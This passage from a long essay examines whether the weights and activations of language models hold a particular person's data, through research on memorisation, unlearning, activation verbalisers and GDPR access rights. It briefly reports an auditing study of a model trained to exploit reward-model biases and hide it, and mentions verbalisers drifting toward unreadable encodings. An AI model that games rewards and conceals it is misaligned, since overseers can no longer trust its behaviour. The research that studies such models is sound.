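The neurons clearly matter more to the target than to other passages, but other passages also depend on them. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also caused substantial losses on other addresses. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may fail to isolate the right neurons, or that the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to remove Verhoeck's address and leave her neighbours' intact.

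Memorised passages also seem to be stored across more than one layer. Switching off about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL erased a passage much more effectively when the neurons were spread over 47 layers, with a few in each, than when they were all in one layer. Layer 1 was the exception, but switching off neurons there also badly affected other memorised passages.

Chang and colleagues searched only the MLPs. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that other researchers have traced memorised text to attention heads instead, and argues that verbatim memorisation is entangled with general language ability. Some of the disagreement may reflect where each team looked. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), for example, examined only attention in three Pythia models, training image-recognition networks on the models' "attention weights" to distinguish kinds of memorisation. Despite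 their name, attention weights are activations, since they record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones in a particular run. The study describes its localisation as indirect.

### How recitation starts and continues

A model may use one mechanism to begin reciting a memorised passage and another to continue. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for both mechanisms in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and kept the 4,047 passages for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting the passage.

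At that point, a single token can affect whether the model reproduces the memorised text. After a prompt about a South Korean fencer, the next token in the memorised text is a full stop, but the model gives "who" a higher probability. If it continues from the full stop instead, it may return to the memorised passage.

The researchers treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by about 33,000 connections. They estimated the importance of each connection by replacing the signal it carried with the signal from a contrasting prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that accounted for at least 85% of the effect:

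- A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, influenced whether recitation started.
- A circuit of 14 connections, or 0.04%, influenced whether it continued.

Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitation already under way, reducing the share of correct memorised tokens from 97% to about 13%. The smaller circuit had much less influence on whether recitation started.

These circuits are used to recite memorised text in general, or at least a broad class of it, rather than any one person's data. Disrupting the same 14 connections reduced the share of correct tokens from 86% to 20% on memorised Enron emails and from 78% to 10% on computer code. Using the circuit to restore memorised tokens was less effective, raising their share only from 5% to 24% on general web text.

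The small size of the circuits may be misleading. They worked poorly when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from matched prompts. In several of the published examples, the deciding token is a full stop or a word such as "who", so the circuits may partly reflect the stock phrasing of Wikipedia biographies. A connection is also much larger than a weight, because it joins whole attention heads and MLPs, each with many weights.

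Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger controls when a model uses memorised text, while the text itself is stored more diffusely. This is only a hypothesis. If it is right, disabling the trigger could stop a model from reciting the page with Verhoeck's number but leave the number in the weights.

### Separating memorisation from general ability

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find the part of the weights that handles memorised text as a whole. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the model's predictions much worse.

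A memorised passage depends on precise settings of certain weights, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved in some direction. But each passage has its own direction. Suppose the curvature for each of 1,000 passages is 100 in its own direction, and changing the weights in that direction does not affect the other 999 passages. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that the model uses for grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. Memorisation therefore shows up in directions where the average curvature is low.

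The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which show how the loss responds to changes in the output.
2. They split each matrix into components. Each component links one input direction to one output direction, and its estimated curvature is λ × μ. Here μ is the average squared size of the inputs along the input direction, and λ is the same for the gradients along the output direction.
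3. They kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 |

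A rival method that learns from examples of memorised text did nearly as well on the training passages, leaving 6% intact, but left 60% of the quotations intact. However, a simpler edit based on the singular values of the weight matrices, which needs no data, did about as well as the curvature method on this model. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotations in a smaller model.

Removing the components affected more than the model's ability to recite text. The edited model scored 95% to 106% of its original results on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one example, it reasoned correctly about three flocks of sheep but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

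Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It hardly changed for the largest city in a country, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies. If Verhoeck's number is in this model, it may well depend on the same low-curvature components. But the model's rare facts about many other people and some of its arithmetic also depend on them, and the method has no step for separating her number from the rest.

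### Whether deleted data is really gone

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely. When they changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation from the edited model rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so some of the text was evidently still recoverable.

Boglioni and colleagues built a more direct test of deletion. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

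They then applied three deletion methods to data about people in three of the groups. AlphaEdit builds on ROME, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without first locating them in the weights. A fourth method, OracleGrad, had an unfair advantage because the researchers specified which weights it should change.

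The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The precision score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right groups shows more sign of the deletion than one from elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Tokens of the addresses still predicted correctly | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
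| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the addresses, even though it changed the weights involved in learning them barely more than other weights. This agrees with Hase's argument that an edit can change the output without being made where the information is stored.

To see whether the data could be recovered, the researchers briefly retrained the models to answer questions about other invented people. They then asked up to 200 times about each of 100 people whose data had supposedly been deleted. After deletion with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, many of the email addresses reappeared. SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. Since the retraining did not include these addresses, the weights must have retained information about them, though a few could have been guessed from the names.

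Deletion could also last without precision. For telephone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, but it lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points. OracleGrad never lowered an MMLU score by more than 1.5 points.

The study also does not show that localisation is impossible. It did not test Hard Concrete, and its version of AlphaEdit used earlier findings to choose which layers to change instead of tracing these particular facts. For an auditor, the main lesson is that a model's failure to output Verhoeck's number after a deletion request is weak evidence that the weights no longer hold it. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), cited by Boglioni and colleagues, found that models often hold more knowledge than appears in their answers.

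### Are there weights that relate to a person?

In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (July 2024), CNIL, France's data protection authority, states that with the current state of the art it does not generally seem possible to identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. It reasons that training adjusts the weights over so many steps that the contribution of each piece of data becomes diffuse. It makes an exception for simpler systems such as support vector machines, whose parameters can contain some of the training examples themselves.

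VISCHER agrees that research may change this, but calls the idea that individual weights refer to a specific person a misconception. Its comparison with a photographed page illustrates this, since nobody can say exactly which pixel belongs to a letter. It thinks research might eventually show how the many weights interact around a person, rather than a set of weights that belongs to her.

CNIL's statement has held up well, since none of these experiments identified the weights that store one person's data in a model trained in the ordinary way. Boglioni and colleagues knew where their data was only because they had put it there, and they could locate it only by groups of 200 people. When they gave each group 1% or 2% of the weights instead of 5%, the models did not memorise the data well enough to use. In the larger model, 5% is roughly 300 million weights, and ordinary text had also changed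 all of them. A classifier trained to detect the effects of this restricted training scored 0.485, barely better than the 0.438 for guessing.

VISCHER is right that many weights act together, but "misconception" is too strong. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons found for one passage lowered the score for that passage by 57.7 points and for other memorised passages by 14.7. Some weights therefore matter much more to one passage than to others, although they are not exclusive to it. In VISCHER's own comparison, no single pixel is the letter, but the letter still occupies one part of the picture, and painting over that part leaves most of the page readable. Memorised text has a location in this looser sense, though its boundaries are much less clear.

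A rough location could be useful for deletion if the damage to other people's data were small. It is much less useful for finding out what a model holds about Verhoeck, because Hard Concrete needs the text of a memorised passage before it can find the neurons, and causal tracing needs a fact that the model already gets right. An auditor using either method to find her mobile number in the weights would have to supply the number first.

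CNIL hopes that influence functions, which estimate how a piece of training data affected the weights, will eventually help. But they too start from a known piece of data. They might show how the clinic's staff list changed the model, if someone already knew that the list was in the training set.

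## Reading activations as text

An auditor can use methods that turn activations into words without already knowing Tamsin Verhoeck's mobile number. The auditor could run her name through a model and read a description of the activation on the name's last token. The description might include something nobody had thought to ask about. But if the model does not recall the number while processing her name, a faithful description of that activation will not contain it, even if the number is in the weights.

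### From single words to sentences

The simplest translation method is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes the weights that turn the last layer's activation into token scores and applies them to an activation from an earlier layer. If a prompt contains only Verhoeck's name and "Ghent" scores highly halfway through the model, the model may have begun to retrieve where she works.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same way, and in early layers it often produces gibberish. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a correction in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the last layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer. The lens then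 computes:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's final table. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, these words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each entry on the list is a single token, although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. The basic lens might therefore show a link between Verhoeck and Ghent, but if it listed likely digits, it would not show their order.

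### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to get whole sentences. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features, whereas a natural language autoencoder rebuilds it from a short text. It uses three copies of one language model:

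1. The target is the model under study. It processes a text and supplies an activation, h.
2. The verbaliser receives h, without the text, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and computes an activation, ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible.

Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a trivial method, which always guesses the average activation h̄:

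variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the trivial method has an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder has an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

At first, the verbaliser produced nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This training typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

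The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes a description and receives a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. Training makes descriptions that earn high rewards more likely, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from moving too far from its starting point. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

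The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so it does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the guesses from Opus 4.5, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their scores rose. The finished verbalisers do not seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained.

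### What the tests on Claude found

Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit, such as one ending in "a ferocious mouse". This is good evidence that descriptions can capture something the model uses.

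The autoencoders also picked up traits of a user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation, and got better at this during training. These traits are personal data, but the model infers them from the conversation and need not have memorised anything. The researchers note that a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on the same test. They use the test to compare stages of training, not to show that the method finds anything a careful reader would miss.

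A description can also accurately report a model's wrong guess about the user, so an auditor who reads "native Russian speaker" in one has evidence only of what the model guessed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had apparently learned from these to guess a user's "real" native language from very slight cues.

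The test most relevant to memorised data used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. AI agents then had to find the underlying cause of this behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

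Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder did not mention it. This is the closest any of these tests comes to reading memorised material out of an activation. It is still very different from finding a telephone number, because a whole set of documents described the study and the model's behaviour depended on it. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

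### How often the descriptions are wrong

To measure errors, Fraser-Taliente's team ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had another model check each claim in its descriptions against that text. Roughly 64% of claims about the general theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details were.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For the couplet about the rabbit, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

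Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming any finding with another method. When they deleted single claims from a description, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

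This advice makes sense for investigating a model's behaviour but is discouraging for personal data. A telephone number or date of birth is a specific detail, and claims about specific details were wrong about three quarters of the time. That figure covers only claims about the text given to the model, which anyone can check. There is no comparable figure for claims about facts the model recalls from its training.

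A later experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives more reason for doubt. Researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on the guesses that Claude writes for the first stage of training. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

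In another version, they told Claude to make every statement false:

| Guesses used in the first stage | Variance explained at the end | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one produced hardly any true claims. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate than it had been before, when 21% of its claims were true. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

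One likely reason is that descriptions usually end by quoting the last word or so of the text. Claude tended to get this part right even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on the closing paragraphs reached 0.67. If the same happened with Verhoeck's name, the verbaliser could score well by quoting the end of her surname correctly, even if it invented the rest.

The experiment used one fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for its own version for that model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder was much more accurate, even though it explained less of the variance (0.61). The 92% rate of false claims can't be assumed to apply to it, but its training objective has the same problem.

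### The reader's own memory

A verbaliser is itself a language model trained on much of the web. Suppose it receives the activation on Verhoeck's name and writes her correct mobile number. The number may have been in the activation, or the verbaliser may have identified her name from the activation and produced the number from its own weights.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been trained to read activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning first trains the reading model to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as the currency of the United States.

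As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activation. With Llama 3.1 8B, this control answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the trained reader, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. Success on such questions therefore does not show that a method has read anything from the target beyond the input text.

They then trained the target on biographies of invented people, so that only the target would have learned those facts. The table compares how often the trained reader and a model given only the text named the right country of origin.

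| Invented biographies | Reader with activations | Model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Same countries, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up names and countries | 0% | 0% |

The second row casts doubt on the apparent success in the first. After the shuffle, the reader's answers matched the original countries better than the ones the target had learned. The reader was apparently inferring the countries from the names, much as GPT-4o seems to have done with many attributes of real Europeans.

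The readers scored zero even though the researchers confirmed that the target had learned the made-up biographies. However, the researchers took activations only from the first 15 layers, and the target may not have recalled the country in those layers. The results therefore don't rule out that other readers could succeed.

In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned about the made-up people and the target had not. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the trained reader gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the larger set of biographies had at most ten possible values for each attribute. But the target had never seen the made-up values, so the reader must have supplied them from its own memory.

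### Activation oracles

There is also evidence that a reader can find facts it has never learned. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples of several kinds. They trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary model, then used it, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of that model, so the oracle could not have memorised what the fine-tuning added.

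One test used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles could also recover biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in the prompt. This is better evidence than a correct answer about a famous person, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's memory could have supplied the new facts.

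It is not yet evidence about someone like Verhoeck, whose number would have appeared, if at all, in a model's main training data. Oracles also have their own weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which makes its scores hard to interpret. In tests by Fraser-Taliente's team, rewording a question changed the scores of similar oracles by up to about ten percentage points. An oracle may also invent an answer to fit a direct question, so an auditor who asks for a telephone number may well get a made-up one.

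### Separating the activation from memory and invention

If a verbaliser outputs a number for Verhoeck, the auditor can first compare it with her real one. The number is too long to guess, so a match practically rules out invention, but it does not distinguish between the other two explanations.

The following tests might. Li and colleagues ran versions of the second and third with invented people, but none of these studies ran any of the tests on a real person's memorised details, so the predictions are based on reasoning, not results.

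| Test | If the activation contains the number | If the reader recalls the number |
|---|---|---|
| Replace her activation with one from an invented name | The number disappears | It probably disappears too |
| Use a reader that never learned her number | The number remains | The number disappears |
| Use the same reader on a target that never learned her number | The number disappears | The number remains |

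The first test is the easiest but the least useful, because a reader that recognises Verhoeck from her activation can no longer do so when the activation changes. The test would only detect a reader that takes her name from the auditor's question.

The second test needs a reader that hasn't memorised the same data as the target. Li and colleagues found that using a different language model as the reader works badly. A reader built from Llama answered 79% of the currency questions about Llama's activations, while one built from another company's model, Ministral, answered none. An oracle lacks the memorised fact only if fine-tuning added that fact to the target after the two models separated. To test a number learned in the main training, someone would have to train a second model without Verhoeck's pages.

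The third test also needs such a model, but as the target. Planted records would make both tests possible in a research model, but not in a finished commercial one.

The auditor could also edit the description, as in the couplet experiment. This would mean changing two digits of the number, reconstructing an activation from each version of the description, adding the difference to the target's activation and checking whether the target outputs the changed number. Such an edit may make the new digits more likely in any context, so the auditor would have to try it on other people's names too. Nobody seems to have tried this with personal data.

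Anthropic's verbalisers start as copies of the target, so anything a verbaliser memorised before its extra training is also in the target's weights. A correct number would therefore be good evidence that the target had memorised it, whether it came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. If it came from the verbaliser's weights, however, the auditor would have extracted the number with an unusual prompt rather than read it from the activation. The auditor would also have to rule out that the verbaliser learned the number during its extra training, for instance from the guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5.

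### Traces of fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even if the auditor has none of the training text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

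δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They translated δ into words with the logit lens and Patchscopes. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something like a recipe.

An AI agent then used these results to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five further questions to the models, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

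The agent recovered details less often. For models trained on false facts, a report could score 2 out of 5 by identifying only the subject, but needed key facts, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees, to score higher. Across all the models, 30% of the agent's reports scored at least 4. For the cake model shown in the paper, the agent recognised technical recipes and scored 3.

These key facts were common to a whole set of training documents, and recovering them is very different from recovering one record among many. If Verhoeck's clinic fine-tuned a model on its patient files, δ might well reveal physiotherapy, patient records and perhaps the clinic's name, which would appear in nearly every file. One patient's telephone number would appear in only one file, so there is little reason to expect it in δ, which is an average that stays the same whatever text the model is reading. This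 is an inference, because the study did not test individual records.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing "cake" whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from before fine-tuning. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

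Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace, because a constant bias towards cakes then causes errors on the ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts already made a large difference. With equal amounts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well with ordinary text added, so part of the improvement there came from less effective training.

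The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A model's main training is broader still, and no earlier trained version exists for comparison. The method is therefore most useful for a company's specialised model, though even there it reveals the subject of the files better than the people in them.

### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more.

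Translating activations into text is proving tractable, although complete explanations have been difficult to produce. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Finding personal data is in one respect harder than monitoring. When a monitor flags a suspicious action, someone can read the transcript to see what the model did. There is no such record for checking a telephone number that appears in a description of Verhoeck's activation, and if she has since changed her number, even she may not know whether the one in the description was ever hers.

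## Reporting the result in an audit or an access request

Tests like these could matter to Tamsin Verhoeck if she asks a company what its model holds about her. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her a right of access to the personal data about her that is processed by a controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. According to CNIL, she can get a free copy of the data and details of its source, its recipients and how long the controller will keep it. The controller normally has a month to reply and can take two more for a complex request.

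When a person asks a company what data it holds about her, the company can look up her name in a customer database, but lawyers disagree about whether a language model contains personal data at all. If the model contains her data, her rights of access, correction and erasure extend to the model itself, and the company needs a legal basis even to store or share the model. If it does not, her rights cover only the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

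### Three answers from lawyers and regulators

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, argues that language models store no personal data. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). The name enters the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which carries information about a person. The model holds only numbers that describe how tokens relate. The authority contrasts these with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because each points to a particular person or their property.

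The authority accepts that people have made models reproduce training data, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Some matches are coincidences. Attacks take expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to confirm a match, which developers rarely publish in full. Under the Court's case law, data is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction attacks may be unlawful and take disproportionate effort.

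The argument about tokens has the same flaw as Yeong's, since the weights can link a name to a fact even if no single token does. The argument about effort is better, but its strength depends on the item. Verhoeck does not need the training data to recognise her own mobile number, and a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. If the weights are downloadable, measuring the probability the model assigns to the number also takes little effort.

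The paper also cites Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence that nobody can adjust a model's parameters selectively without risking its overall function. But Anthropic changed the feature's activation in that demonstration, not the weights, so it provides little evidence about whether the weights contain personal data.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that some models are themselves personal data. They give four replies to the Hamburg authority and to its Danish counterpart, which had compared a model to a statistical report:

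- The format does not matter. A JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read its contents directly.
- Nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get an answer about that person.
- Data can be personal even if it is partly wrong.
- Researchers can find and edit personal data in a model. They changed GPT-J 6B, a small open model, to answer "Macron" instead of "Trump" when asked for the US president's last name.

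The last reply is the weakest, because the edited model still answered "Trump" when asked about the president in a different way, and even a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored. The original answer already showed that the weights link the office to the name.

Their claim covers only models from which someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify a person. A model could meet that condition because it has memorised Donald Trump's date of birth, even if it has memorised nothing about Verhoeck.

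VISCHER accepts that a model can contain personal data, but argues that whether it does depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. OpenAI processes personal data when it runs GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A manufacturer that uses the same model for an industrial task without personal content presumably does not, because nobody would expect its staff to write a prompt that brings such data out. On this view, two companies with identical weights could correctly give Verhoeck different answers.

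### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, an EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, adopted Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) takes the view that models trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases, so authorities must assess each one. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are so unlikely as to be "insignificant":

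- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time.
- Someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment has to cover every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) defines direct extraction as identifying people from the model's parameters through white-box attacks. If a developer designed a model to produce information about people in its training data, the model contains personal data and the GDPR applies.

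This conflicts with treating the Hamburg view as a general rule. A provider can still argue that its model is anonymous, but it needs evidence, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* points out. The Board's opinion is not a court judgment, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority wrote its paper. In 2025, Nolte and colleagues were still waiting to see how courts would handle it.

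"Insignificant" is also hard to apply to a measured probability. An item that will almost certainly not appear in one answer may well appear at least once in thousands of answers, so an audit report should give the probability and the number of attempts rather than just state that the risk is low.

### Does a controller have to analyse features?

VISCHER argues that analysing a model's features to answer an access request is "legally not required". A controller has to provide the personal data it processes, and it processes the data in a model only by sending prompts and receiving output. It should therefore answer the request using prompts like those it normally uses. Analysing features would not produce the data that the controller otherwise processes.

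The claim that processing happens only through prompts is weak because, as Nolte and colleagues note, the GDPR's definition of processing includes storage. If the weights contain Verhoeck's number, a company that stores the weights on its server is processing the number even if nobody asks for it. The Board's test also covers what other people could extract from the weights, not just what the company's prompts bring out. CNIL adds that the assessment must consider people who should not have access to the model. Even if a company uses a model only for translation, someone who steals a copy could give it any prompt.

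But the Board's test determines whether a model is anonymous, not how a company must answer an access request. It undermines VISCHER's reasoning but doesn't create a duty to build a dictionary of features. CNIL's position is partly compatible with VISCHER's view that context matters, since it accepts that a public model and one used by a few employees may need different levels of testing. If a model is not anonymous, safeguards around it, such as the robust filters that CNIL (2025) recommends, may still take the use of the whole system outside the GDPR. The provider then has to test the system against attacks in every case.

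VISCHER's conclusion is still right for now, but mainly for a technical reason. No feature analysis has been shown to recover an unknown item such as Verhoeck's number, so running one would give the company nothing to send her. If a method could do this at reasonable cost, the Board's test would presumably have to cover it, and a company would find it harder to justify ignoring it.

### Choosing the prompts and filtering the answers

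VISCHER suggests four ways to answer a request:

1. Run standard prompts, such as "What do you know about [name]?"
2. Search the company's logs for past prompts and outputs about the person.
3. Let the person write the prompts.
4. Explain what training data the developer used, or at least where it came from.

VISCHER considers the logs closest to the purpose of the right of access, because they show what the company actually did with the person's data. For a general chatbot, which people use in unpredictable ways, VISCHER prefers prompts that the person requesting access writes. Verhoeck would know which forms of her name appear online and could write her prompts in Dutch.

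VISCHER filters out invented answers by varying the prompt's wording and the temperature, and keeping only the answers that stay the same. It asked GPT-4o for Maximilian Schrems's date of birth 21 times this way, and all but one of the answers were 11 October 1987.

This filter could remove the data Verhoeck wants to find. If the model gave her mobile number in 1% of its answers, which is far above chance, the answers would still vary and her number would look like an invention. The company should therefore compare the varying answers with her real details before discarding them, and run the same prompts with invented names as a control.

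VISCHER would leave invented details out of a reply about the model's contents, because the model does not contain them. But CNIL treats output about an identifiable person as personal data even if it is completely false. A reply should therefore have separate lists for what the model outputs and what the evidence shows it memorised. ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had been convicted of murder would belong only in the list of outputs.

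The company also has to make sure the data is about the right person. Zurich has two lawyers called David Rosenthal, so even a correct answer about "the Zurich lawyer David Rosenthal" could concern either man. If a model produces a telephone number for Verhoeck that belongs to someone else, sending it to her would disclose that person's data.

### What to tell the person

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can show it cannot identify someone in its data must tell that person so if possible, and the person can then supply more information. CNIL expects most developers to be able to show this for a model's weights. It recommends that developers tell people what information would help identify them, and that developers of generative models prepare a list of carefully chosen queries to check what a model may have memorised about someone.

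The reply then depends on the result:

- If the developer can identify the person and establish that the model memorised their data, it must confirm this.
- If it can neither establish nor rule out memorisation, it should tell the person that the model may have memorised training data about them.
- If it still has the training data, it can confirm that it used the person's data and that the model may have memorised it.
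- If the person wants a copy but the developer cannot find everything the model memorised, it should send the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs with their data.

Most people in Verhoeck's position would probably get the second answer, which is unsatisfying but more accurate than telling them that the model holds nothing about them. Nolte and colleagues would add that nobody can extract all the personal data from a model, that models may invent things, and that the answers are approximations.

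Anthropic says on its privacy pages that it does not link personal data it incidentally collects for training to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find a person's data in response to a request. Someone worried about an answer from Claude can send the company their name and email address, the prompt, a screenshot or details of the answer, and any web addresses the answer referred to. Anthropic then considers the circumstances under local law and may decline the request for a lawful reason, such as a public interest in keeping the information available.

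This procedure would suit Holmen, who had a screenshot of a false answer. It is much less useful to Verhoeck, who wants to know whether such an answer exists and has nothing to send. She could question Claude herself first, but she would learn little from a few failed attempts.

### Testing a whole model

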